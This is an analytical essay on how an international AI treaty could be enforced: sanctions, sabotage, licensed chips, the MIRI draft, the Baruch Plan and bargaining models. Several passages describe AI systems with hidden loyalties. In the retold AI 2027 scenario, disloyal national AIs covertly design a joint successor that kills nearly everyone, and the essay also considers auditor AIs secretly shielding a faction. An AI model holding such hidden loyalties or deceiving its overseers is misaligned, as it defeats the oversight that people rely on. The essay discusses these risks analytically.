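A quick response is useful only if it stops the violator. The other parties could cut off its supplies, attack its data centres, or fit its chips with controls that block forbidden work. But anyone who can stop a violator can also coerce a state that has kept the rules, so a treaty has to restrain its enforcers too.

### Cutting off chips and trade

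Governments usually start with sanctions because they carry less risk of war. The obvious target is the supply of AI chips. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that a powerful state could interrupt this supply for months or even years, because the production of the most advanced chips is easy to disrupt.

An embargo works well against slow violations but hardly at all against fast ones, because it blocks new chips without affecting those the violator already has. Suppose the violator's stock would otherwise double every year, and it can break out once it has done a certain amount of computation. If breakout would have taken six months, an embargo from the first day delays it by five weeks. If it would have taken three years, the same embargo stretches the time to about ten.

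Some governments put up with sanctions. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006, and kept its weapons despite the United Nations sanctions that followed.

The parties could at least save time by choosing their response beforehand. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit in advance to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals model weights or attacks American AI infrastructure. The detailed plan would be largely secret, and the public version deliberately less specific. A vague public commitment leaves a government free to choose its response or to back down. A treaty that openly listed its penalties would make backing down more embarrassing, though still possible.

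### Sabotage and attack

In 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an international moratorium on advanced AI and said its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Two years later Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a version that could begin without a treaty, which they named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after nuclear Mutual Assured Destruction. Under MAIM, a state that sees a rival approaching dominance would sabotage the rival's project, and because each side expects this, both hold back. The attacks would start with covert sabotage and escalate if necessary to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and attacks on other assets.

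States have sabotaged dangerous technology before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied sabotage of Germany's nuclear programme in the Second World War and cyberattacks on those of Iran and North Korea. North Korea still built its bomb, which illustrates an objection in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage usually delays a project without ending it. Developers who discover a corrupted training run can go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the program that wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but both kept advancing, though more slowly.

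If sabotage stops each attempt with a probability of 90%, a state that tries five times still has a 41% chance of getting through at least once. Iskander Rehman and colleagues, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, also point out that a state loses its programme whether it halts the programme itself or lets a rival wreck it. A failed attempt therefore leaves the state almost no worse off than stopping voluntarily, and with Yudkowsky's payoffs the saboteurs would need a 99% chance of success to deter anyone.

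Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. If it ignored repeated warnings, it would also reveal its intentions, and other states could justify stronger measures. This is a fair defence of sabotage as a way to slow a race, but it gives little reason to rely on sabotage as the last safeguard near a cliff, where a delay of a few months may change nothing.

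#### Knowing when to strike

A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project needs to know when to act. Hendrycks suggested acting when the rival has thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI considers this dangerously late, and thinks AI takes over research too gradually for states to notice the change. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped that the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish activity that it can't see without inspections. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* likewise argues that the proposal underestimates how hard it is to observe a rival's progress.

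Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections automated research takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to intervene. They add that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested how devastating it would have to be. But a secret research programme is harder to notice than a power cut caused by a cyberattack. The two positions overlap, because Hendrycks and Khoja also want verification in the more stable forms of MAIM, and MIRI wants deterrence to begin earlier, with more visible things such as chip factories and large concentrations of computing power.

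#### No second strike

Nuclear deterrence is a poor guide to what would happen. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that makes a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

(*I* + (1 − *p*) × *D*) / *p*

Here *p* is the chance that the strike disarms the other side, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is what the attacker loses just by trying. If *I* is 10, *D* is 1,000 and *p* is 5%, the prize has to be worth 19,200. Without retaliation, *D* is zero and a prize of 200 is enough. In a race for human-level AI, the loser has no second strike, because the winner already dominates it in every domain. The other states therefore have to act before the winner finishes. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this and describe MAIM as pre-emption.

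Pre-emption may also start the war it is meant to avoid. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that rivals might risk nuclear escalation to keep the United States from acquiring powerful AI alone, if they saw this as a threat to their sovereignty. Wildeford also criticised the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he and Oscar Delaney argued that a victim may not know who sabotaged it, and that the United States and China are probably only months apart.

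*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on missiles alone. A government might then fire at the wrong data centre because its rival had started hiding its real work. Governments need to protect model weights from thieves and terrorists, as *AI Security Priorities* urges, but mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) works only while their rivals can still break into their systems.

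#### What happened when drones hit data centres

On 1 March 2026, during a war unrelated to AI treaties, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third, in Bahrain, was damaged. The Uptime Institute described this as the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from putting out fires, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The outages also disrupted banking and payments (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*).

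Data centres are clearly easy to hit, but ending an AI project is harder, since the attackers would have to destroy every site where the violator could continue and every copy of its model. The disrupted payments also matter to a disagreement about where to put data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted them far from cities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* doesn't require this, partly because MIRI expects that a violator's data centres could probably be shut down without much collateral damage. That may be true of a site that only trains AI models, but shutting down a site that also runs a country's banking systems can harm people far away.

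### Chips that refuse

A chip that blocks forbidden computations would make most of these attacks unnecessary. In one proposed design, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a secure processor beside each AI chip checks what the chip is about to do and blocks anything outside the rules. Both sit in an enclosure that disables them if someone tampers with it. The design is "flexible" because the parties can change the rules with a software update if enough of them sign it. If the design works, enforcement is immediate because forbidden computations never start.

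The MIRI draft mentions two simpler options. Officials could install kill switches in each other's data centres, so that either country could permanently shut down the other's chips, or every new chip could need regular licences from several parties to keep running. A violator might block the signal to a kill switch by cutting a cable, but this wouldn't keep a licensed chip running, because the chip stops unless a new licence arrives. If licences last 30 days, the violator's chips stop an average of 15 days after the other parties decide not to renew.

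The number of signatures a licence needs determines who holds the power. If one is enough, a violator can license its own chips. If America and China must both sign, either can shut down the other's economy by refusing to sign during a dispute over something else, such as trade. With three parties and two required signatures, no party acting alone can license its own chips or shut down another's economy, although two can still act together against the third.

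No existing chip controls could stop a state. The MIRI draft adopts an estimate of two to five years to develop controls that could withstand a capable government that fears being caught. It expresses the hope that engineers could then retrofit existing chips in another one or two years, if inspectors already knew where the chips were. Hidden chips would have no such controls. The parties would also be putting a means of shutting down much of their economies into millions of machines, and an enemy who found a flaw in the controls could use it for a first strike.

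### What the MIRI draft allows

The draft uses the term "Protective Actions" for sabotage, seizures and military strikes against AI development. Outside emergencies, a state must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. As soon as security permits, it must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the action to change a regime or take territory. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

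The procedure before that point is quick. An accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council then orders an inspection, the state has 24 hours to open the site. Inspectors could be inside six days after the complaint if the Council decides on the day it hears the explanation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the explanation alone may take ten days.

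The Council initially consists of the United States and China, and it orders inspections by consensus. Either country can therefore veto an inspection of its own territory, and probably also a finding that it broke the agreement. The draft works around this by letting any party act alone if it has "credible evidence". The Council reviews the action afterwards, but the consensus rule would presumably let the state that acted veto a verdict against itself.

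Enforcement between the two leading powers would thus depend on what each was prepared to do to the other, much as under MAIM. The agreement adds better evidence, agreed limits and a promise by the target not to retaliate. The promise is the weakest part, since a state that has already broken the treaty has little reason to keep it. The legal basis is also insecure. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers have long disputed how far it permits an attack in anticipation.

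Against smaller countries, the draft is much stronger. They have no veto, and they depend on others for their chips.

### Leaving the treaty to an AI

People may hesitate to carry out a threat, and committees take time to act. In the darker of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese governments address both problems by giving enforcement to an AI. Their AI systems propose a joint successor, Consensus-1, supposed to serve both countries. The two sides then refit their hardware with tamper-evident chips that run only Consensus-1. They do this simultaneously and in small steps, so that neither gains by backing out halfway.

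The exchange would solve the commitment problem, because neither government could break the treaty afterward. But both national AIs are already disloyal, so they design Consensus-1 to pursue a compromise between their own goals, and it later kills nearly everyone. The story is fiction, written as a warning, but it shows how two governments could each guard successfully against the other while failing to notice that their own AIs were cheating them.

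Before trusting such a system, each side would have to establish several things:

1. The AI's instructions match the treaty, including in cases that the negotiators did not foresee.
2. Training has produced a system that follows these instructions, with no hidden loyalty to the other side, to its builders or to goals of its own.
3. The machines that matter run only the approved version, and neither side can retrain or overrule it alone.
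4. The AI tools that helped to design and test it were trustworthy themselves.

A government can tolerate very little doubt about whether a joint AI secretly serves its rival. Suppose it values sharing at 10 and the rival's domination at −1,000. A 1% chance that the AI serves the rival then cancels the whole benefit of sharing. If the government starts with a 10% suspicion, an audit must catch about 91% of hidden loyalties for a clean result to reduce that suspicion to 1%. The best tool in *AuditBench* has a 58% success rate, and at that rate a clean result would still leave a suspicion of about 4.5%.

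Under a legal proposal called "treaty-following AI", each state keeps its own AI agents but builds them to refuse any instruction that would breach a particular treaty. No shared system controls both sides, so a hidden fault in any one system does less damage. But instead of examining one AI, the parties have to check every agent that could break the treaty and make sure that the other government has no agents in reserve that would breach it. They must also agree on who interprets unclear clauses. Otherwise, each state's agents may follow their own government's reading.

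The proposal would become more useful as governments hand over more of their work to AI. While people still run weapons programmes, a government can get round an AI that refuses by asking a person instead. If AI agents did nearly all the research, their refusal would be a serious obstacle.

### Is the enforcer the winner?

A treaty against domination may need an enforcer that can see everything and stop anyone, and such an enforcer would closely resemble the singleton the treaty was supposed to prevent.

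Whether the enforcing authority is a singleton depends on how much else it controls. An inspectorate that counts chips has no control over taxation or territory, which Bostrom's singleton would have, and the United States could expel it. A system like Consensus-1 would clearly qualify. An authority that licenses chips falls somewhere in between. If AI came to run most factories, banks and armies, the power to switch it off would amount to power over nearly everything else.

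Bostrom and Yudkowsky both thought some singletons would be acceptable. A singleton can end arms races, and it need not run people's lives. Without a higher authority, nobody could stop the murderer in Yudkowsky's example from tormenting the captive minds in his private star system.

Hanson was wary of what it would take to create a singleton. Whoever sets one up has to deal with everyone who refuses to join, and his warning about total war applies to a well-meaning coalition as much as to a conqueror. The MIRI draft illustrates the problem, because a state's consent means little if it refuses to join or wants to leave. The draft's Protective Actions also cover states that never signed. A state that leaves must give a year's notice, surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips and the equipment for making them, and remain open to attack if it later tries to build superintelligence.

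MIRI argues that the present course is more authoritarian than enforcing a treaty. It says a private company will probably build superintelligence, perhaps in partnership with government agencies, leaving between one and ten people in control. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is near and its owners can control it. If superintelligence is decades away, the surveillance would begin long before the danger it is meant to prevent.

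### Capturing the monitor, and keeping the leaders ahead

Under the MIRI draft, training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. The developer must give the coalition's technical staff supervised access to its code and data, and these staff pass everything they learn to the American and Chinese governments. A French or Indian laboratory would thus need permission from its two strongest competitors, who would also learn about its work. The United States and China can amend the agreement without anyone else's consent, so together they could exempt themselves and tighten the rules for others. A stable alliance between them might itself become a singleton.

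*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same technical rules but divides the power differently. Its council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and none has a veto. Inspections need a majority vote. The agency keeps what it learns about declared training runs confidential unless it finds a violation. A developer may go ahead if the agency neither answers its application nor asks for more time within 30 days.

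Giving more states a vote makes it harder for one or two of them to capture the monitor, but a council that needs too many votes will never act. Suppose 15 members vote independently, each with a 70% chance of voting against a real violator and a 20% chance of supporting a politically motivated false accusation. The results are as follows.

| Votes needed | Chance of acting against a real violator | Chance of approving a false accusation |
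|---|---|---|
| 8 of 15 | 95% | 0.4% |
| 10 of 15 | 72% | 0.01% |
| 15 of 15 | 0.5% | practically zero |

A simple majority looks best here, but states vote with their allies. If the 15 members voted as three blocs of five, the council would act against a real violator 78% of the time and approve a false accusation 10% of the time.

The head of the agency is another possible target for capture. In both drafts, this official can change the training limits immediately if delay would pose a security risk. The change lasts 30 days without the council's approval, although in the MIRI draft either country can veto it. The clause is presumably meant for tightening the limits quickly, but its wording would also allow the official to relax them. In 30 days, 100,000 H100 chips could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit. Negotiators could easily fix this by allowing emergency changes only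 to tighten the limits.

Even honest enforcement would tend to preserve the existing order. Between 50 and 100 AI models had exceeded the *Tentative Draft*'s training limit by mid-2025, and people could go on using them. A country without such a model would never be allowed to train its own. The draft also reserves for its parties any AI chips that could lead to superintelligence, with a presumption that sales to outsiders will be refused. Critics have made similar complaints about the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear powers. Hosting AI services for poorer members would reduce the inequality, but those members would still depend on their hosts.

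### A coup in a compliant country

A president or company director could respect every limit an international treaty sets on AI training and still use AI to seize power at home. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain why advanced AI might make this easier. Until now, anyone who wanted to take over a country has needed the help of many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that replaced them could remove this check.

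They describe three ways this might happen. Leaders might openly deploy AI systems that obey them personally, for example in the army. A few developers might build secret loyalties into systems that everyone else believes are neutral, and these systems might then pass the loyalties on to the successors they help build. Or a small group might have exclusive access to AI that is far better at planning, persuasion and cyberattack than anything its opponents have.

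Some treaty measures would make a coup easier. The MIRI draft brings each country's large chip clusters into declared facilities within 120 days, so a faction would have fewer buildings to seize. Secrecy rules can leave only a handful of people with access to the best models. The *Tentative Draft* provides for monitoring the whereabouts of certain AI researchers, and a government could use the same records to control its critics.

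Foreign inspectors might notice preparations for a coup, such as training that makes a military AI model obey one man, but it is less certain how a rival government would use the discovery. It could inform the inspected country's parliament, blackmail the plotter, or keep quiet because it would rather deal with him.

### Restraining the enforcer

The most direct check on a coup is an AI system that refuses unlawful orders, whoever gives them. Such a system can take over some of the role that reluctant soldiers play today. Treaty-following AI also relies on the ability to refuse orders, so developing that ability could serve both purposes. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to adopt clear rules requiring such refusals and to let independent experts test AI systems for secret loyalties. The tests should also cover the AI systems that inspectors use, because an auditor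 with a secret loyalty could ignore the projects of whoever it serves.

They also want several independent bodies to have access to powerful AI, so that no single office has a monopoly. Within a country, this might mean giving courts, legislators and auditors systems as good as the president's. The international equivalent is to divide the work among institutions. One could collect the evidence, another could judge it, and a third could hold some of the signatures needed for chip licences, so corrupting one would not be enough to control enforcement. Each division slows enforcement, however, and on a steep landscape the parties may not have much time.

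Expiry dates guard against an authority that outlives its purpose. Both drafts are of unlimited duration, with a review every three years, and both are hard to change, since either America or China can block a change to the MIRI draft and any party can block one to the *Tentative Draft*. This protects the limits from short-term pressure, but also protects the enforcers' powers. A fixed end date for the whole treaty would be dangerous too, since everyone would prepare to race on the day after. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and its members decided in 1995 to extend it indefinitely. An AI treaty could keep its limits on training in force while letting powers such as access to researchers' records lapse every few years unless a large majority renews them.

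Published audits help only if somebody can act on them. The public statement that must accompany a Protective Action lets outsiders compare what a state said it would destroy with what it destroyed. Inspectors could also publish how many sites they visited, how often a party refused them access, and how many alarms proved false, without disclosing anyone's code. These figures would not expose a well-hidden plot, but they would make it harder for an inspectorate to treat friendly parties leniently year after year.

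## Whether the parties would sign before anyone leads

A treaty that carefully divides power among its enforcers can still fail because nobody signs it. Each government will compare the treaty with what it expects from racing, so a clear leader has less reason to sign than a government that can't tell who will win.

### An even race and a lopsided one

Suppose two parties race for a prize of 1,000, and the loser gets nothing. Each values a share of the prize at its square root, so the whole prize is worth 31.6. At even odds, the race is worth half that, 15.8, to each party. An equal split gives each party 500, which is worth 22.4, so both prefer to split.

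Now suppose one party has a 90% chance of winning. The race is worth 28.5 to it, the same as a guaranteed 810, so it will accept no less than 810. Its rival's 10% chance is worth 3.2, the same as a guaranteed 10. They can still agree on any division that gives the favourite between 810 and 990, but the favourite will refuse an equal split.

In general, a party with a chance *p* of winning needs at least *p*² × 1,000.

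| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite will accept | Least its rival will accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| 70% | 490 | 90 | 420 |
| 90% | 810 | 10 | 180 |
| 99% | 980 | 0.1 | 20 |

The favourite stops accepting an equal split once its chance of winning passes about 71%. The MIRI draft sets the same training limits for the United States and China. This is roughly an equal split, so the draft suits rivals who think the race is close. A clear leader would ask for better terms, such as a larger share of the permitted chips, but the extra chips would make it easier for the leader to break the treaty later.

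A party that pulls ahead after signing will want to leave, so signing early does not remove the commitment problem. It does help, because the parties can still agree on terms that suit both and have time to give up the means of cheating before either has a lead to exploit.

Uncertainty also helps only if the parties recognize it. If each believes it has a 75% chance of winning, each will demand at least 562.5. Their demands total at least 1,125, so no division of the prize will satisfy both, although an outsider might consider the race even.

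A shared danger, by contrast, makes the favourite more willing to sign. Suppose the race has a 20% chance of ending in an accident that leaves both parties with nothing, and a treaty would remove this risk. The 90% favourite will then sign for 518 instead of 810. If the risk is 22%, it will accept an equal split. A leader's estimate of the accident risk may therefore affect its decision as much as its estimate of its lead.

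Whether the parties would sign depends on how much better it is to have everything than to have half. Eric Drexler's essay *Coercive Cooperation* assumes it is hardly better, because advanced AI could make both sides enormously rich. In its payoff table, cooperation is worth 95 to each side, domination is worth 100 to the winner, and subjection is worth -100 to the loser. With these numbers, a party should prefer cooperation to a race unless its chance of winning exceeds 97.5%. Drexler admits that the small gap between 95 and 100 may understate how much a side would value crushing an adversary or recovering sacred national soil. He thinks governments reject cooperation mainly because they can't imagine a stable defence that would protect both sides.

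Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion from the assumptions of people who want to race. They argue that if superintelligence would let its owner defeat a nuclear power, a race to build it risks pre-emptive war, loss of control and an extreme concentration of power at home. A state that cares most about its survival should therefore prefer mutual restraint even to a race it might win, and should race only if it expects others to. They call this a trust dilemma.

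In a trust dilemma, verification can be enough to get a treaty signed. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, racing alone 8, racing against a rival 4, and holding back while the rival races 0. The state should hold back if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too, and inspectors could plausibly provide that much confidence. But if the state valued racing alone at 1,000, as Yudkowsky's AI did, it would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. Katzke and Futerman's argument doesn't rule out leaders who think they can win safely.

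### When it is dangerous to know the score

Inspection also lets each party see how well the other is doing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how such knowledge affects a race without a treaty. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster in which everyone loses everything. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

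Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capability, and one is ahead by 0.3. The team that is behind has nothing to lose, so it drops every precaution. The leader stays ahead only if it keeps its safety at 0.3 or lower, which means at least a 70% chance of disaster. If it were ahead by 1 or more, it could take every precaution and still win.

The next table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two teams with an enmity of 1. The model draws each team's capability at random between zero and an upper limit. A higher limit makes skill matter more in the race and recklessness matter less.

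| Upper limit on capability | Risk if no team knows any capability, even its own | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the big risks but seldom win. When everyone knows everything, even a very strong leader takes risks if its rival is close behind. With a limit of 2 and full knowledge, halving the enmity lowers the risk from 42% to 23%, while having five teams instead of two raises it to 67%.

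In this model the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck by adding a "decisiveness" number, which sets how much a small lead matters. A team whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's has a 52% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, 65% at 6 and 99% at 50. In the paper's main example, full knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above 6. Below that, full knowledge makes the race safer, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, and those who discover that they are close gain little by cutting corners.

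Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented some of that build-up. In the space race, accurate information had the opposite effect. The launch of Sputnik showed the Americans that they were narrowly behind, and they hurried to catch up. These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and national pride alone could explain much of the space race.

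*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Emery-Xu and colleagues, presents a model in which a larger gap between rivals reduces the risk if their rivalry is mild but increases it if their rivalry is bitter.

Yudkowsky's cliffs are an extreme case of decisiveness, so these models are a reason to be cautious about treaties that provide information without setting limits. Daley considers one such treaty, under which the United States and China would declare their large training runs to warn each other but could keep developing AI. He thinks it plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. If a lead could last, the party behind might welcome the warnings, but the leader would have no reason to take part. If the leader did take part, both sides might learn that the race was close and cut corners. Limits on training would have to start at the same time as the monitoring.

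Decisiveness can also rise while the parties are still negotiating. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work, and the American project had become secret and very expensive. A treaty would have been easier to justify to a government in 1939, when it would have had little idea what it was giving up, but few politicians would then have seen a need for one.

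### The Baruch Plan

The closest historical precedent is the 1946 attempt to put nuclear energy under international control. The United States was the only country with the bomb, so the negotiations took place after one party had already taken the lead.

In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission with its first resolution. To prepare the American position, a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, turned to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, one of the five, contributed many of the ideas. The Acheson-Lilienthal report came out in March.

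The consultants rejected a treaty under which countries would run their own nuclear plants and inspectors would check that they weren't making bombs. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for weapons, so the inspectors would have had to judge what a government intended. The report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could produce bomb material. Countries could do less dangerous work under licence. Any uranium mine or enrichment plant outside the authority's control would then be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The MIRI draft's training limits similarly prohibit a large run regardless of its purpose.

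The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, everyone would notice, and the other countries would have plants of their own. The United States would share its knowledge and give up its monopoly in stages, but the report left the timetable to negotiation and said little about punishing violators.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan. Baruch kept the international authority but thought a treaty without penalties was worthless. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that violators must face swift and certain punishment, and that no country could use its veto in the Security Council to escape it. Once an adequate system of control was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones. Acheson thought the punishment clause added nothing to the treaty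 and would almost certainly make the Soviet Union refuse.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would first ban nuclear weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and then work out controls. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto, since the United States could count on most of the votes in the United Nations. In July, while the talks continued, the American navy tested two atomic bombs on a fleet of old ships at Bikini Atoll.

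On 30 December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without the Soviet Union, so the vote achieved very little. The talks continued until 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Each proposal required the other side to give up its protection first. The Baruch Plan would have opened Soviet territory to foreign surveyors and stopped the Soviet bomb project while the United States kept its weapons for an unspecified period. Gromyko's proposal would have taken away the American advantage before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

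The two governments also had different expectations of how long the American lead would last. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to catch up. Soviet leaders knew that they had a large project and stolen American designs, and their first reactor started up on 25 December, five days before the vote. The United States was therefore asking a rival that expected to catch up soon to accept terms suited to a long American lead. Baruch's changes made little difference if Stalin would have rejected any plan that denied him the bomb, and historians still disagree about whether he would have.

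Baruch's plan shows that a leading state may offer to share. American officials made the offer partly because they thought their monopoly would end anyway. A state that expected its lead in AI to become permanent would not have this reason, so the conditions for a treaty near one of Yudkowsky's cliffs may be worse than in 1946.

### Three inspections or seven

Two governments that want a treaty still have to agree on how much evidence is enough. In the test-ban talks of 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States demanded seven. Science could not settle this seemingly technical disagreement, as an invented example shows.

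Suppose seismometers record 50 suspicious tremors in a year, and inspectors visit some of them at random. If one tremor is a secret test, three inspections have a 6% chance of finding it, and seven have a 14% chance. If ten are secret tests, three inspections have a 50% chance of finding at least one, and seven have an 81% chance. A government that thinks one secret test would be a catastrophe should reject a treaty that allows only three or seven inspections. A government that worries only about a long series of tests might accept either number, especially if it thinks a 50% risk of exposure would deter the other side. Seismologists can improve the estimates, but they can't decide how much harm a missed test would do.

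Opponents of a treaty can exploit this. Daley, who draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, gives the example of cavity decoupling, in which a state muffles a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its usefulness depended on the local rock, the difficulty of digging the cavity and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a test ban assumed that everything would go well for the cheat and called any remaining possibility of cheating unacceptable. Supporters stressed the difficulties and the consequences for a state that was caught.

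An AI treaty is open to the same dispute. A critic can always describe a hidden data centre small enough to escape a proposed monitoring system, and engineers can't prove that there isn't one. Daley suggests that the parties test evasion methods together before their positions harden, and publish the results with their margins of error. Scientists from many countries did similar work for the later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it took two decades. Daley thinks AI would need this work to go much faster, in short cycles that could begin unofficially.

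### Calls for a slower pace in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, the letter that AI company employees signed in July 2026, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It did not ask for an immediate halt or say when governments should slow down.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman agreed with Amodei's aim and promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators would resemble the foreign inspectors in the AI Frontiers proposal, but a rival government would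 have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by an American company.

The Institute for Progress considered what the American government could do without first deciding whether to slow AI development. The institute wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced AI models, to have a budget of at least $84 million a year. The centre would lead a consortium with industry to develop verification technology, build test sites for monitoring hardware and offer prizes. The consortium would also coordinate building a data centre whose work inspectors could verify completely. Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor foreign computing without anyone's cooperation. Most of this would be useful whether or not a treaty followed, and it is needed because most designs for continuous monitoring have not been built.

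IFP defines pacing more narrowly than a halt. Governments would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous. If companies reached those thresholds, governments would encourage them to move chips and staff to safety research or to new uses of existing AI. A sceptic gives up little by agreeing to this, because nothing happens unless the danger appears. But someone has to set the thresholds and recognise when a company has reached them, and by then progress may be very fast.

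IFP's recommendation to lengthen the American lead through tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment fits less easily with a treaty. A longer lead would give the United States more time, which is valuable if used for safety, and more leverage, which may win it better terms. However, it would also move the United States towards the lower rows of the bargaining table, where the favourite demands nearly everything.

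Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control agreements in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy. They claim that China favours such agreements for two reasons. It intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would enforce a treaty at home while the Communist Party would not. It is also behind in the most advanced models and chips, so it gains if everyone else slows down.

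China may well gain from slowing its rival, and in the bargaining example the weaker party accepts almost any deal. But wanting a treaty because one is behind doesn't show an intention to break it. Dodge and Hochberg infer that intention from China's record in trade agreements and from comparisons with the Soviet Union and with Germany after the First World War. Their evidence is a good reason to demand strong verification, but it would be a reason to refuse any treaty only if verification were impossible.

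Dodge and Hochberg argue that verification is nearly impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email without any change that an inspector could see. This is a serious objection to a ban on particular uses, but a weaker one to a limit on large training runs, which inspectors would enforce by tracking chips and electricity. They also name chipmaking machines and power supply as points where one country can hold back another, and inspectors can count both. According to a note to the article, Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, and the section's ideas came from one author's conversation with Claude.

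### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The White House opposes a deliberate slowdown. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his administration's preferred word for AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* also quotes him calling the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that people had to watch.

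His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has described the race in winner-take-all terms, warning in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won it (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). If he is right, the United States has strong reasons both to race and to insure itself against losing. Which reason prevails depends on how likely its leaders think they are to lose.

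The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

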